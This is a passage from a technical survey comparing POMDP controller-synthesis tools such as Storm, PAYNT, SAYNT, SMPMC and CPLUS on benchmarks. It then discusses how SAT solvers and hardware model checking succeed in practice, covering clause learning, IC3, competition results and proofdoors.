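4. PAYNT resumes its search, using Storm's policy to decide which actions to try first and where to add memory.

In step 2, the agent can start PAYNT's controller in any node. If x(s, n) is the probability of success from state *s* and node *n*, the cut-off value of a belief *b* is

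maxₙ Σₛ b(s) · x(s, n).

In the four-state model, the controller that always chooses α already makes this value exact at the initial belief, so Storm does not need to explore at all.

For step 4, SAYNT lists the actions that Storm's policy uses under each observation. PAYNT first searches only the controllers that use these actions, then searches the rest, because the restriction might exclude the best controller. If Storm's controller is better than PAYNT's and uses three actions under some observation, PAYNT allows at least three nodes for that observation.

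After each round, the user can use either controller. PAYNT's is usually only slightly worse and often ten to a hundred times smaller. The smaller size matters if the controller must run on a simple device or people have to understand it.

Andriushchenko and colleagues built a model called Lanes+, on which both methods fail when used alone. In its main part, an agent repeatedly crosses three circular lanes with eight positions each. The agent sees the lane but not the position, and the position determines which action moves it to the next lane. An optimal controller needs eight nodes to count positions, and about 10⁴³ controllers have the required form. Larger versions of the two small models follow this part. The objective is to minimise the total cost.

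Within 15 minutes, Storm alone found a controller with a cost of 18,870, and PAYNT alone found one with a cost of 8,223. Giving PAYNT's controller to Storm a single time reduced the cost to 6,471. SAYNT reached 4,805, which equals a lower bound from the grid method of Bork and colleagues, so its controller is optimal up to rounding. The model was designed to need both methods, so this result shows that alternating between them can help, but not how often it does.

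### SMPMC: a model checker inside a constraint solver

SMPMC, the method in *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking*, uses the constraint solver Z3 to search for a controller. The user supplies a model, a value that the controller must reach and any logical constraints on its choices. Z3 fixes the choices one at a time, and Storm checks whether the remaining choices can still lead to a controller that reaches the required value.

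The paper's example is a beetle that wants to reach the north-east corner of a small grid. It must go in the same direction on tiles of the same colour, and in different directions on blue and yellow tiles. With four colours and four directions, there are 256 ways to assign directions to colours before the second constraint is applied.

Suppose Z3 has chosen north for yellow, south for red and west for blue, but has not yet chosen for green. Storm solves the MDP in which the beetle may go in any direction on each green tile. Even then the beetle cannot be certain of reaching the corner, so no choice for green will work.

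Storm also finds that the beetle never reaches a red tile under these choices, so the direction for red cannot have caused the failure. It therefore reports a conflict between only "yellow north" and "blue west". Z3 will never try this pair again, which eliminates 16 combinations instead of four. Storm finds such conflicts with little computation by checking which choices affect the part of the model that the beetle can reach. These conflicts may not be the smallest possible.

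For a POMDP controller with fixed memory, Z3 assigns an action and a next node to each combination of node and observation. There are finitely many possible assignments, and each complete assignment yields an ordinary Markov chain that Storm can check. Given enough time, the search either finds a controller that satisfies the constraints or proves that none does. As with PAYNT, this proof covers only the family of controllers that the user specified.

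With Z3, a user can add constraints that would be hard to build into PAYNT's splitting rule, such as requiring the controller to fit into a decision tree with five nodes or to work in several environments. If the beetle may start in any of three corners, Z3 first picks a set of directions and then searches for a corner from which they fail. It adds any failure it finds to the constraints and tries again.

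In a larger example, a robot had to collect four rocks on a six-by-six grid without knowing which of several layouts it was in. SMPMC found a five-node decision tree that works for every layout. The robot drifts to the left of its intended direction 10% of the time, and the tree uses this drift to send it along a spiral that eventually covers the whole grid.

### CPLUS: learning a controller from a planner

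PAYNT and SMPMC both search a family of limited size, which becomes difficult when a good controller needs many nodes. CPLUS instead learns a controller from a planner that chooses sensible actions. Chakraborty and colleagues use DESPOT as the planner, which simulates possible futures from the current history and returns the next action. DESPOT handles large models but provides no guarantee and does not produce a complete policy.

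The input is a POMDP, a set of bad observations and a threshold α for the probability of staying safe forever. The learning method is a version of L*, an algorithm by Dana Angluin for reconstructing a finite automaton from answers to questions about it:

1. Ask DESPOT which action it would take after various short histories, and record the answers in a table.
2. Group histories that lead to the same recorded actions. Each group becomes a node of a controller.
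3. Let Storm compute the probability that this controller stays safe. If it is above α, return the controller.
4. Otherwise, Storm returns a finite set of runs that end in a bad state and have a total probability of at least 1 − α. Look for a point on these runs where DESPOT would have acted differently, add it to the table and return to step 1.

Chakraborty and colleagues illustrate the loop with a robot on a four-by-three grid. The robot sees only the colour of its cell. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9, and a failed move leaves the robot where it is. The robot must avoid some bad cells and the edge of the grid with probability above 0.7.

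From the first answers, CPLUS builds a one-node controller that always goes right. Storm finds that four successful moves in a row take the robot off the grid. This happens with probability 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656, but the total chance of failure must stay below 0.3. DESPOT would have chosen to go up after the third move, so CPLUS adds this case to the table. The new four-node controller goes right three times and then moves up and down between two safe cells. The robot reaches these cells as planned with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, so the controller passes. Its product with the grid has at most 48 cell-node pairs, not counting those outside the grid.

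If DESPOT's policy is safe enough to meet the threshold, step 4 always finds a disagreement. If DESPOT would have taken the same actions on all of the runs Storm returned, these runs would have the same probability under DESPOT's policy. The policy would then fail with probability at least 1 − α and could not meet the threshold.

Chakraborty and colleagues call the resulting guarantee relative completeness. If the planner follows a policy that a finite-state controller can reproduce and that stays safe with probability above α, CPLUS terminates with a certified controller. It may stop before it has learned the whole policy, because it accepts any controller that passes the check.

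The formal theorem instead scores the planner's policy using a discount factor supposedly close enough to 1 for a good score to imply safety. No single factor below 1 guarantees this for every policy. With the experiments' factor of 0.95, a policy that is certain to cause a late disaster can still score almost perfectly. If DESPOT followed such a policy, CPLUS could find no disagreement and would report failure. The guarantee therefore has to refer to the actual probability of staying safe. The certificates are unaffected, because Storm computes that probability without a discount.

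CPLUS handles reaching a target by limiting the number of steps and treating a missed limit as a safety violation. A controller that succeeds within the limit also succeeds without one, so the certificate remains valid. But the limit may be too low for any controller to meet the threshold.

If CPLUS fails to find a good controller, that proves less than searching a whole family of controllers without finding one. There may be no good controller, or DESPOT may just not have followed one. If DESPOT's policy needs unlimited memory, CPLUS may never stop. The condition for success is that DESPOT's policy is safe and needs only finite memory, which users usually cannot check in advance.

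## What the benchmarks show

Researchers usually don't know whether a good controller needs much memory, or how many beliefs an agent can reach, until they run a tool on the model, so how often the tools succeed has to be measured. The evidence comes from a handful of papers, in which developers mostly test their own tools. Some of their models now have exact values, while for others the proven bounds rule out almost nothing.

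### Ten models with infinitely many beliefs

In 2020, Storm's developers tested its grid method on an Intel Xeon Platinum 8160 processor with 32 GB of memory. The time limit was one hour for runs with a fixed grid and 30 minutes for the version that refines its own grid.

The developers found that every model in the older PRISM suite has a finite belief MDP. The value of a finite belief MDP is computable, so undecidability was never an obstacle for these models. This weakens the case for optimism about practical tractability, because *Verification and Control of Partially Observable Probabilistic Systems* reports its useful results on that suite.

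Some models needed too much memory. Crypt-6 has about 70,000 states, and Storm found its exact value, 0.2, in 8.5 seconds by listing about 20,000 beliefs. A network model with about 20,000 states required 30 million beliefs and took ten minutes. Storm ran out of memory on Netw-3-8-20, another network model of similar size.

A small change can make a finite belief MDP infinite. In the 17-state model Grid, a robot tries to reach a goal at the lowest average cost. If its moves always succeed, it can reach 2,423 beliefs, and Storm computes the exact minimum cost, 4.13, in under a second. If each move fails with probability 0.1, the model still has 17 states but infinitely many reachable beliefs. Storm can then prove only that the minimum cost is at least 4.61, and the best known policy costs 4.70.

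The developers also added three new families of models. In Drone, a drone must reach a target while avoiding a randomly moving obstacle that it can see only from nearby. In Refuel, a vehicle that cannot observe its own position must reach a target without hitting an obstacle or running out of energy. In Rocks, a robot collects rocks without knowing in advance which ones are worth collecting, and is penalized each time it uses a noisy sensor.

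The table gives the best lower and upper bounds for the ten models with infinite belief MDPs in the main comparison. The objective is to maximise a probability in Drone, Refuel and Grid-av, and to minimise a cost in the others. The last column adds bounds from experiments in 2022 and 2023.

| Model | States | Bounds in 2020 | With later results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2, error 0.1 | 15 | 6.32 (closed) | 6.32 |
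| Grid, error 0.1 | 17 | 4.61 to 4.70 | 4.61 to 4.70 |
| Grid, error 0.3 | 17 | 6.18 to 6.31 | 6.18 to 6.31 |
| Grid-av, error 0.1 | 17 | 0.93 to 0.94 | 0.93 to 0.94 |
| Refuel-06 | 208 | 0.67 (closed) | 0.67 |
| Refuel-08 | 470 | 0.45 to 0.58 | 0.45 to 0.51 |
| Drone-4-1 | 1,226 | 0.84 to 0.96 | 0.89 to 0.94 |
| Drone-4-2 | 1,226 | 0.96 to 0.97 | 0.97 (closed) |
| Rocks-12 | 6,553 | 20 (closed) | 20 |
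| Rocks-16 | about 10,000 | 26 to 44 | 26 (closed) |

"Closed" means that the bounds agree to the printed digits. This is now true of five models. Three more have bounds within about 2% of each other, and Refuel-08 and Drone-4-1 remain clearly open. (The later papers list slightly different numbers of state-action pairs for Drone and Refuel, so the last column may combine bounds for slightly different versions.)

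In the Refuel-06 benchmark, a vehicle that sees its position succeeds with probability 0.98, which is an upper bound for a vehicle with only partial observations. Storm's refined grid lowered that bound to 0.67. A known policy achieves this value, so no policy based on partial observations does better.

The 2022 experiments, with 64 GB of memory and a time limit of two hours, improved on the earlier results mainly for two models. On Refuel-08, Storm again found a policy with a value of 0.45, this time in under a second, and a grid of resolution 8 lowered the upper bound from 0.58 to 0.51. On Rocks-16, plain cut-offs gave a policy with a cost of 44. Clipping reduced the cost to 26, which matches the lower bound from 2020.

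PRISM did worse on these models. Even at the coarse resolution of 4, it finished within the hour on only four of the ten models, none of which had more than 17 states. For Grid-av it returned bounds of 0.21 and 1.0, compared with Storm's 0.93 and 0.94. Storm's developers attribute its speed to engineering and to building the grid only where it is needed.

### The SAYNT results

The 2023 paper on SAYNT covers more kinds of models. Andriushchenko and colleagues gave each tool 15 minutes on a single core of an Intel i5-12600KF processor with 64 GB of memory. They left out models for which PAYNT or Storm found the expected optimum within seconds.

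The table lists 12 of the study's 14 main models, ordered by number of states. The controller is the best that SAYNT found. The proven bound comes from Storm's grid method and limits what any policy can achieve. The last column gives the difference between the two numbers, divided by the larger one.

| Model | States | Goal | Best controller | Proven bound | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
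| Tiger-95 | 14 | maximise | 50.38 | 159 | 68% |
| 4x3-95 | 22 | maximise | 1.89 | 2.24 | 16% |
| Hallway | 61 | minimise | 12.55 | 11.5 | 8% |
| 4x5x2-95 | 79 | maximise | 2.08 | 3.26 | 36% |
| Milos-97 | 165 | maximise | 41.99 | 80 | 48% |
| Refuel-06 | 208 | maximise | 0.67 | 0.78 | 14% |
| Drone-4-2 | 1,226 | maximise | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1% |
| Lanes+ | 2,741 | minimise | 4,805 | 4,805 | 0% |
| Rocks-12 | 6,553 | minimise | 20 | 17.8 | 11% |
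| Refuel-20 | 6,834 | maximise | 0.24 | 0.99 | 76% |
| Drone-8-2 | about 13,000 | maximise | 0.96 | 0.99 | 3% |
| Netw-3-8-20 | about 17,000 | minimise | 10 | 4.31 | 57% |

The number of states does not predict the gap. Tiger-95, the smallest model, has the second-widest gap, while Drone-8-2, about 900 times larger, has one of the narrowest. The rank correlation between states and relative gap is −0.12. Storm's developers reached the same conclusion in 2020 and found that the number of observations is no better a predictor.

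Within a family, the number of states matters more. In the 2020 experiments, the bounds for Refuel met with 208 states, were 0.13 apart with 470 and 0.40 apart with 892. With 6,834 states, the value of SAYNT's controller is 0.75 away from the proven bound. Other factors also matter. Drone-4-1 and Drone-4-2 both have 1,226 states, but the drone can distinguish 384 observations in the first and 761 in the second. The bounds meet for Drone-4-2 but not for Drone-4-1.

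The number of states also depends on how the model is encoded. *POMDP Example Domains*, an online library of planning problems, lists the Milos maze with 20 states, but the SAYNT version has 165. This is probably because SAYNT's input format allows only one observation per state, so a state with a noisy sensor has to be split into several.

### Loose bounds and weak controllers

A wide gap can mean that the controller, the bound, or both are poor. Andriushchenko and colleagues use their bounds only as "rough estimates" of the optimum and say that the true distance from it is unclear. For some models, the earlier experiments with Storm and PRISM show which of the two is poor.

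For Rocks-12, the controller's cost of 20 is optimal, since Storm had already proved in 2020 that 20 is the minimum. The table's lower bound of 17.8 is loose, which accounts for the entire 11% gap. The same is true of Refuel-06, where the 2020 value of 0.67 equals that of SAYNT's controller.

For Netw-3-8-20, the gap of 5.69 in the table comes from both SAYNT's controller and the lower bound. The controller has a cost of 10. In 2020, PRISM found a policy with a cost of 6.77 for what appears to be the same model, and Storm proved that no policy costs less than 6.72. At least 3.23 of the gap is therefore due to the controller and at least 2.41 to the bound. PRISM took about half an hour, twice SAYNT's time limit, so a longer run might have helped SAYNT as well. SAYNT, the newest tool, was not the best on this model, and the SAYNT paper does not compare its controllers with PRISM's.

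No such evidence exists for Refuel-20. The upper bound of 0.99 excludes very little and is probably loose, judging by the smaller Refuel models. In Refuel-08, for instance, a vehicle that sees its position succeeds with probability 0.99, but one that does not can succeed with probability at most 0.51. A policy is therefore unlikely to come near 0.99 in Refuel-20, but the best policy could still be much better than 0.24. Better search has already raised the known value a great deal, since the controller found by PAYNT alone succeeds with probability 0.02 and the one found by Storm alone with 0.15.

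When the two tools ran separately, Storm found a better controller than PAYNT on 11 of the paper's 17 models, PAYNT did better on five, and they tied on one. The differences were often large. On Tiger-95, Storm found a controller worth 50.38 in less than a second, while PAYNT's best was worth 7.93 and took nine minutes to find. On Drone-8-2, PAYNT reached 0.90 and Storm 0.68.

SAYNT was at least as good as both on 16 of the 17. The exception was the model Query-s3, on which SAYNT reached 482 with its default settings and PAYNT alone reached 502. SAYNT reached 511 only after PAYNT's share of each round was lengthened from 60 to 90 seconds, and a user with a new model would not know which setting to change.

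### Models with a built-in discount

Three of the models in the table have names that end in 95. *POMDP Example Domains* contains a file called tiger.95 and describes it as the tiger problem with a discount factor of 0.95, so the names in the SAYNT study probably refer to a discount too. (The 97 in Milos-97 is a year. The maze comes from a paper at the AAAI-97 conference.)

SAYNT's underlying engine does not support discounting directly, so the discount has to be part of the model. The usual way to model a discount factor of 0.95 is to end the run with probability 0.05 after every step. The run then lasts at least *t* steps with probability 0.95ᵗ, which is the weight that discounting gives a reward *t* steps in the future.

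If the three models work like this, the earlier calculation for discounted rewards applies. For rewards of up to 100, looking 238 steps ahead keeps the error to at most 0.01. In the classic tiger problem, where opening a door starts a new round, the belief depends only on how many more hints have pointed to one side than to the other. This difference can take at most 477 values over 238 steps, so a program has to consider at most 477 beliefs, which takes very little time.

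The gap between 50.38 and 159 for Tiger-95 therefore probably comes from using a method for undiscounted models on a discounted one, rather than from the difficulty of the problem. The grid method gives the agent a little extra information at every step, which can add up to a large advantage in a game that lasts 20 steps on average.

In a preliminary comparison, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that SARSOP, a planner designed for discounting, beat SAYNT on most benchmarks at common discount factors. When the factor was very close to 1 and the agent could reach many beliefs, SARSOP typically failed to improve on its starting point, and SAYNT did better.

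Without the three discounted models, the rank correlation between the number of states and the relative gap rises to 0.22. With only nine models left, that correlation is still too weak to be useful for prediction.

### Safety grids and card games

The 2026 paper on CPLUS shows the clearest contrast between Storm and PAYNT. Chakraborty and colleagues ran the tools with a ten-minute limit on an Intel Xeon Gold 5218R processor with 251 GB of memory. PAYNT and CPLUS had to find a controller that succeeds with a probability above a given threshold. Storm had 60 seconds to explore beliefs and then computed the best value it could, which took several minutes on some models.

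One group of tests uses random grids with sides of 5, 10, 15 and 20 cells, with five grids of each size. A tenth of the cells are holes, which the robot must never enter. The robot starts in a random safe cell and cannot tell safe cells apart. Each move fails with probability 0.1, leaving the robot where it is.

Storm explored between 3 million and 18 million beliefs but returned a lower bound of 0 for every grid size. The bound is valid but uninformative, because the policy Storm guesses for beliefs at the frontier of its search does not keep the robot safe forever. PAYNT found one-node controllers that keep the robot safe with probability above 0.5 on 19 of the 20 grids, in at most about 0.01 seconds each.

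These grids are easy for PAYNT because the robot needs no memory. A one-node controller can only repeat the same move, and presumably the robot ends up pushing against a wall, where it is safe. When a tenth of the cells are holes, the path to the wall in a given direction is clear about 82% of the time in a 5-by-5 grid and about 44% in a 20-by-20 grid. PAYNT can choose the best of four directions, so most grids have a controller that passes. The one failure was on one of the largest grids, and it is unclear whether a controller with more memory would have passed.

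The result also depends on running Storm alone. If Storm used PAYNT's controller at the frontier, as it does in SAYNT, its bound would be at least as good as that controller's value. Chakraborty and colleagues did not include SAYNT in their comparison.

Storm, however, does better on the card games described earlier. The player has to name the missing or duplicate card within 2*N* steps, where *N* is the number of cards. The number of beliefs is finite, so Storm can solve small games exactly. For a three-card deck with one card missing, it gives a winning probability of about 0.97, which a hand calculation confirms. The player draws five times and guesses on the sixth step. All five draws show the same card with probability 1/16, in which case the guess is right half the time, so the player wins with probability 31/32.

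A good player has to remember which cards have appeared, so PAYNT's search soon becomes too large. With a missing card and a five-card deck, Storm reached the value of 0.85 in eight seconds using 919 beliefs, while PAYNT found no controller above 0.5. CPLUS found one with 118 nodes in 45 seconds. When CPLUS learned from Storm's policy instead of from the planner DESPOT, it needed only 47 nodes and 16 seconds. With a duplicate card and five cards, only Storm succeeded, finding a value of 0.51, just above the threshold, after 93 seconds.

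The next table shows the number of successes on the random grids and on the 15 other tasks in the paper's main comparison, including the card games, hallways and mazes. For Storm, success means computing a value above the threshold.

| Tasks | Storm | PAYNT | CPLUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 random grids, threshold 0.5 | 0 | 19 | 8 |
| 15 other tasks, thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99 | 15 | 10 | 14 |

Running both Storm and PAYNT would have solved 34 of the 35 tasks. Chakraborty and colleagues similarly recommend a portfolio of tools. They present CPLUS as a useful part of it, although in their results it solved no task that both Storm and PAYNT failed to solve. On some models, however, CPLUS produces a deterministic controller of moderate size where PAYNT finds none and Storm's policy is larger or randomized.

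The tools were not tested on exactly the same task. In the hallway models, Storm could use random choices and unlimited time, while CPLUS had to reach the target within 100 steps. In a model with 24 states, Storm needed only three beliefs and 0.01 seconds, CPLUS took about a minute, and PAYNT failed. PAYNT's times on other tasks were short partly because the thresholds were low. On a version of Refuel with 270 states, PAYNT took 0.07 seconds to find a policy that passed the threshold of 0.5, while Storm took almost five minutes to find one worth 0.72.

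### A larger collection and the tool competitions

The experiments tested SMPMC, the method that combines Z3 and Storm, on 372 tasks. They used one core of an AMD Ryzen 5965WX processor, with 16 GB of memory and a 30-minute limit. SMPMC solved 262 tasks (70%), either by finding a suitable controller or by proving that the given family contains none.

On 106 tasks without extra constraints, SMPMC solved 88 and PAYNT's standard method solved 86. PAYNT was the only tool to solve eight of these tasks, and SMPMC was the only one to solve five. On 82 tasks that require one choice to work under many conditions, such as one policy for several environments, each tool solved 43, including 16 that no other tool solved. Together they solved at least 59 of the 82, so the two tools complement each other.

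The remaining tasks add requirements such as fitting the policy into a small decision tree. SMPMC solved 77 of the 112 tasks that combine this with several environments. No other tool supported these tasks, so SMPMC's developers wrote a simple baseline that gives the whole problem to Z3 at once, and it solved 24.

The collection contains fewer distinct models than tasks. Those 112 tasks, for example, use only 14 models, each with eight different tree sizes. Some tasks involve choosing among ordinary Markov chains, which have no hidden state, so the overall success rate of 70% is not specific to POMDPs.

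Independent competitions would be better evidence, but they offer little so far. QComp, a friendly competition for quantitative verification tools, began in 2019 with models ranging from Markov chains to probabilistic timed automata, but did not include POMDPs. The 2023 edition added POMDPs and other advanced models, but its report surveys what the tools can do more than it ranks them, and it describes tool support for these models as "in its infancy". The tools have improved since then, but results on a handful of robot grids and protocols do not establish how they compare on other kinds of models.

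### How researchers choose the models

Experiments in this field often reuse the same models. The SAYNT paper takes most of its benchmarks from the two Storm studies and from the 2022 paper in which Andriushchenko and colleagues introduced PAYNT's search for POMDP controllers. Versions of Refuel and Rocks appear in the Storm, SAYNT, CPLUS and SMPMC experiments. Success on another variant of Refuel therefore adds much less evidence than success on a new kind of problem.

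Reusing benchmarks also lets developers tune a tool to them. SMPMC's developers write that PAYNT's strategies had been optimised for the tasks that had no extra constraints. In 2020, Storm's developers tried five other settings for refining the grid and often got similar results, which is some evidence against strong tuning. But they used the same models, so this does not show how the settings work on other models.

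Familiar benchmarks can contain mistakes too. Storm's developers had to correct modelling errors in Crypt and Maze, two models from the PRISM suite. A tool can compute the right answer for a model that does not describe the intended system, and the error would not show in the bounds.

Most of the models are grids, mazes, games or small protocols that researchers wrote by hand, several of them to demonstrate a method. Lanes+, for example, was designed to need both halves of SAYNT. The 20 random grids in the CPLUS paper were not chosen one by one, but they all come from the same simple generator. None of the studies draws its models from a list of systems that engineers needed to verify.

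Selection can also make the tools look worse. Andriushchenko and colleagues made their set harder than the collections it came from by leaving out models that PAYNT or Storm solves in seconds. They say they chose models to show each method's drawbacks as well as its advantages. The 2022 Storm study likewise left out models whose finite belief MDPs Storm could explore completely. Counting only the published gaps would therefore underestimate how often a tool succeeds on the full collections. However, a system too large to write as an explicit POMDP never becomes a benchmark, and its absence makes the tools look better.

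The papers also report failures differently. The 2020 Storm tables mark every run that exhausted its time or memory. The SAYNT tables give the value of the best controller found within the limit, so even a tool that made almost no progress has a number, such as PAYNT's 0.02 on Refuel-20. The CPLUS tables show a dash both when the method ran out of time and when it gave up because the planner's policy was not good enough. The CPLUS paper also reports no upper bounds, which its comparison does not need, so a failure may mean that no policy meets the threshold.

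Time limits range from ten minutes to two hours, on four different processors. These differences matter less for models that run out of memory, because a faster processor only makes them fail sooner.

### Expectations for a new model

The benchmarks show that the tools can solve some POMDPs with infinite belief MDPs, since five of the ten models in the first table are now solved. One solved model would be enough to show this. The result does not justify concluding that the tools can solve half of all POMDPs, because estimating their success rate on new models requires a sample that resembles those models.

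The number of reachable beliefs and the memory that a good policy needs are better indicators of difficulty than the size of the model. The hardest cases in these studies, such as the larger Refuel models, combine many reachable beliefs with a policy that neither tool finds easily. A user can sometimes guess these features from the application. For example, a protocol with a fixed number of rounds has finitely many beliefs, while a robot with unreliable movement often has infinitely many.

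Running the tools on a model is usually a better test than guessing from its similarity to benchmarks, because such guesses are uncertain. It takes minutes, and the resulting controller value and proven bound are valid for that model even if it resembles no benchmark. An engineer who gets bounds of 0.96 and 0.97 for a drone model does not need to know how Storm performs on other drones.

A wide gap is harder to interpret because an early result does not show whether more time will help. After one minute in the 2020 experiments, Storm's upper bound was 0.75 for Refuel-08 and 0.87 for the Refuel model with 892 states. By the time memory ran out, the bound for Refuel-08 had fallen to 0.58, but the other bound was still 0.87.

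## What SAT solving and hardware verification do and do not show

Optimists about POMDP tools often cite SAT solvers as a precedent. SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a Boolean formula's variables makes the formula true. It is NP-complete, yet solvers almost routinely handle formulas with hundreds of thousands or even millions of variables (Buss 2018, *(Un)Reasonable (In)Effectiveness*). Malik and Zhang (2009) attribute this to the fact that no adversary designs the formulas that arise in practice.

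SAT therefore shows that a worst-case theorem can be a poor predictor of how hard a problem is in practice. Whether this is a reason for optimism about POMDPs depends on how SAT solvers succeed and whether similar methods could work for POMDPs.

### Learning from a failed guess

Solvers work on formulas written as a list of clauses. A clause is a set of alternatives, at least one of which must hold. Suppose that a long formula contains these three clauses, where ¬a means that *a* is false:

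1. ¬a or ¬d or e
2. ¬d or f
3. ¬e or ¬f

The solver guesses that *a* is true, then *b*, then *c*, and nothing follows from these guesses. It then guesses that *d* is true. Clause 1 now forces *e* to be true, because its other literals are all false, and clause 2 forces *f* to be true. Clause 3 does not allow *e* and *f* to both be true, so the guesses cannot all be right.

A simple solver would set *d* to false and carry on. Each time it later changed *b* or *c*, it would try *d* again and run into the same contradiction. With 20 irrelevant variables in place of *b* and *c*, this could happen about a million times.

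A clause-learning solver works out which guesses caused the failure. Combining clauses 3 and 1 eliminates *e* and gives "¬a or ¬d or ¬f". Combining this with clause 2 eliminates *f* and gives "¬a or ¬d". The solver adds this new clause to the formula, returns to the point just after it guessed *a*, and sets *d* to false. It will never again try *a* and *d* together, whatever the values of the other variables.

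Logicians call each of these combinations a resolution step. It takes one clause containing *x* and another containing ¬x, and merges the rest of both into a new clause. If the solver derives a clause with no alternatives left, the formula has no solution, and the learned clauses form a proof that a separate program can check.

### From circuits to formulas

Hardware verification uses SAT solvers on a problem that is probably harder than SAT. A circuit with *n* memory bits has up to 2ⁿ states, and deciding whether it can ever reach a bad state is PSPACE-complete. Finite-horizon planning for POMDPs is in the same class.

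Bounded model checking looks for a failure after exactly *k* steps. It makes a copy of the circuit's variables for each step and builds the formula

Init(s₀) ∧ Next(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Next(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ Bad(sₖ).

Here Init describes the starting states, Next the possible steps and Bad the failure states. A solution to the formula is a complete run that ends in failure, and an engineer can replay it. If the formula has no solution for any *k* up to 50, the circuit has no failure in the first 50 steps, but it may have one later.

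A three-bit counter starts at 0 and adds 2 at each step, returning to 0 after 6. If the bad state is 7, bounded model checking finds no failure at any depth. Because the counter returns to 0 after four steps, a short search covers every state it can reach. But a 64-bit counter of the same design goes through 2⁶³ states before it repeats.

IC3, an algorithm that Aaron Bradley published in 2011, avoids long formulas by using many small checks of single steps. In the three-bit counter, only state 5 leads to the bad state 7. IC3 uses the SAT solver to check whether the counter can reach 5 in one step from the start. The counter cannot, so IC3 can exclude 5, which is 101 in binary. The same argument holds without the first two bits, so IC3 drops them to exclude more states. The resulting clause, "the last bit is 0", excludes 1, 3, 5 and 7 together.

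This clause holds at the start, every step preserves it, and no bad state satisfies it. A condition with these three properties is called an inductive invariant, and it proves that the circuit is always safe. The same clause works for the 64-bit counter. In harder circuits, IC3 may have to take a state that can lead to a bad one, trace it back through several steps, and learn thousands of clauses before they form an invariant. If it traces a bad state back to the start, it has found a failure.

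### Recent competition results

Annual competitions measure how well these methods work. The table combines results from Codel, Fazekas and colleagues (2025), *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*, and Preiner, Froleyks and Biere (2025), *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025*. Safety problems concern whether a circuit can reach a bad state, and liveness problems whether a required event eventually happens.

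| Track | Problems | Solved by the best tool | Time limit per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, sequential | 400 | 327 (82%) | 5,000 seconds |
| SAT, parallel | 400 | 337 (84%) | 1,000 seconds |
| Hardware, safety | 330 | 274 (83%) | 1 hour |
| Hardware, liveness | 264 | 220 (83%) | 1 hour |
| Hardware with memory arrays, safety | 310 | 165 (53%) | 1 hour |

These rates probably understate the tools' success in routine use, since the organisers look for difficult problems. For the hardware competition, they started with 20,532 problems and removed 5,412 that every entrant solved within ten seconds. They then sampled randomly from the rest, limiting how many could come from one family.

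SAtRes, a research group in Karlsruhe, reports in *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) that the winner of that year's sequential SAT track solved 276 problems. The group's own solver, Mallob, solved 300 with 32 processor cores and 1,000 seconds per problem, and 301 with 800 cores and 200 seconds. The larger setup had five times as much total computing time but solved only one more problem, so the problems Mallob left unsolved seem to need a better method more than a bigger computer.

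Both competitions require certificates. SAT Competition's *Output Format* requires a solver in the 2026 main track to output a proof when it reports "no solution", and a formally verified program checks the proof. In the hardware competition's safety track, a tool must supply either a run that ends in failure or a certificate that the circuit is safe. Finding the answers in the safety and liveness tracks took 900 hours of running time, and checking them took 33 hours. The checkers rejected 23 of 833 failing runs and 9 of 992 safety certificates.

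Froleyks, Yu and colleagues found in *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition* that producing certificates did not slow tools down much. The winner of the first competition to require certificates beat the previous best tool, which did not produce them.

### Why are these formulas easy?

Knowing why the solvers succeed would help predict whether their success carries over to other problems. Vijay Ganesh and Moshe Vardi surveyed the main candidate explanations in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of SAT Solvers* (2020) and left the question open. In an earlier column, Vardi wrote that researchers have "no understanding" of why the solvers' particular heuristics are so effective.

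Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors*, tested several explanations on 766 families of formulas from hardware verification. ("CDCL" stands for conflict-driven clause learning.) Each family describes one circuit at depths from 1 to 100. The running time of the solver CaDiCaL grew linearly with depth in 333 families, faster than linearly but not exponentially in 268, and exponentially in 148. The other 17 fitted no clear pattern. About a fifth of the families therefore became exponentially harder with depth, even though hardware verification is the solvers' most successful application.

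The study used CaDiCaL without some of its usual techniques, such as simplifying the formula first, so the full solver might do better. A good explanation should still separate the linear families from the exponential ones.

A formula has low treewidth if its variables form a tree-like network whose parts are separated by small groups of variables. An algorithm can then solve the parts in turn, in time linear in the size of the formula and exponential in the treewidth. Formulas from bounded model checking are long chains with one link for each step of the circuit, so their treewidth stays bounded as the depth grows. This algorithm would therefore scale linearly on all 766 families, so treewidth cannot explain why clause learning scales linearly on some and exponentially on others. Treewidth is also often large in industrial formulas, and a bound of 100 already allows a factor of 2¹⁰⁰ in the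 running time.

A backdoor is a set of variables whose values, once fixed, make the rest of the formula easy. With a backdoor of 20 variables, a solver needs to try at most about a million easy cases. Extensive experiments by Zulkoski and others ruled out backdoors as an explanation for why industrial formulas are easy to solve. Zhang and colleagues cite these earlier experiments and did not measure backdoors themselves.

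**Community structure.** In many industrial formulas, but not in random ones, the variables fall into clusters with few clauses between them. Earlier studies found that solving times correlate with this clustering. In the new experiment, however, clustering was equally strong in linear and exponential families. Theorems that guarantee short proofs for clustered formulas also rely on unrealistic assumptions.

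When a clause-learning solver shows that a formula has no solution, its run contains a resolution proof. If every such proof is long, the solver cannot be fast. The existence of a short proof does not guarantee a fast run, because the solver still has to find one. An idealised solver that always guesses correctly can do so, but Albert Atserias and Moritz Müller proved in 2019 that finding a resolution proof of nearly the shortest length is NP-hard.

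Zhang and colleagues favour a more specific version of this last idea, which they call a proofdoor. It divides a formula into consecutive parts and summarises the information the solver has to keep after each part. For the counter, whatever the depth, the solver only has to keep the fact that the last bit is 0 after each step, so every summary is a single clause. *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* (2026) proves that formulas with small enough summaries have short resolution proofs, which an idealised solver can find efficiently.

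In the experiments, CaDiCaL usually built small summaries step by step on the linear families. On the exponential families, the sampled summaries grew exponentially, and the solver typically did not build them in order. Scrambling a formula from a linear family, which leaves its meaning unchanged, led to larger summaries and slower solving.

This is better evidence than the other explanations have, but it comes from one type of formula. The sampling also cannot rule out small summaries in an exponential family, since the researchers might have missed them. Proofdoors describe easy instances but do not yet provide a quick test for them, because computing the summaries takes much of the work of solving the formula.

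### Small formulas that stay hard

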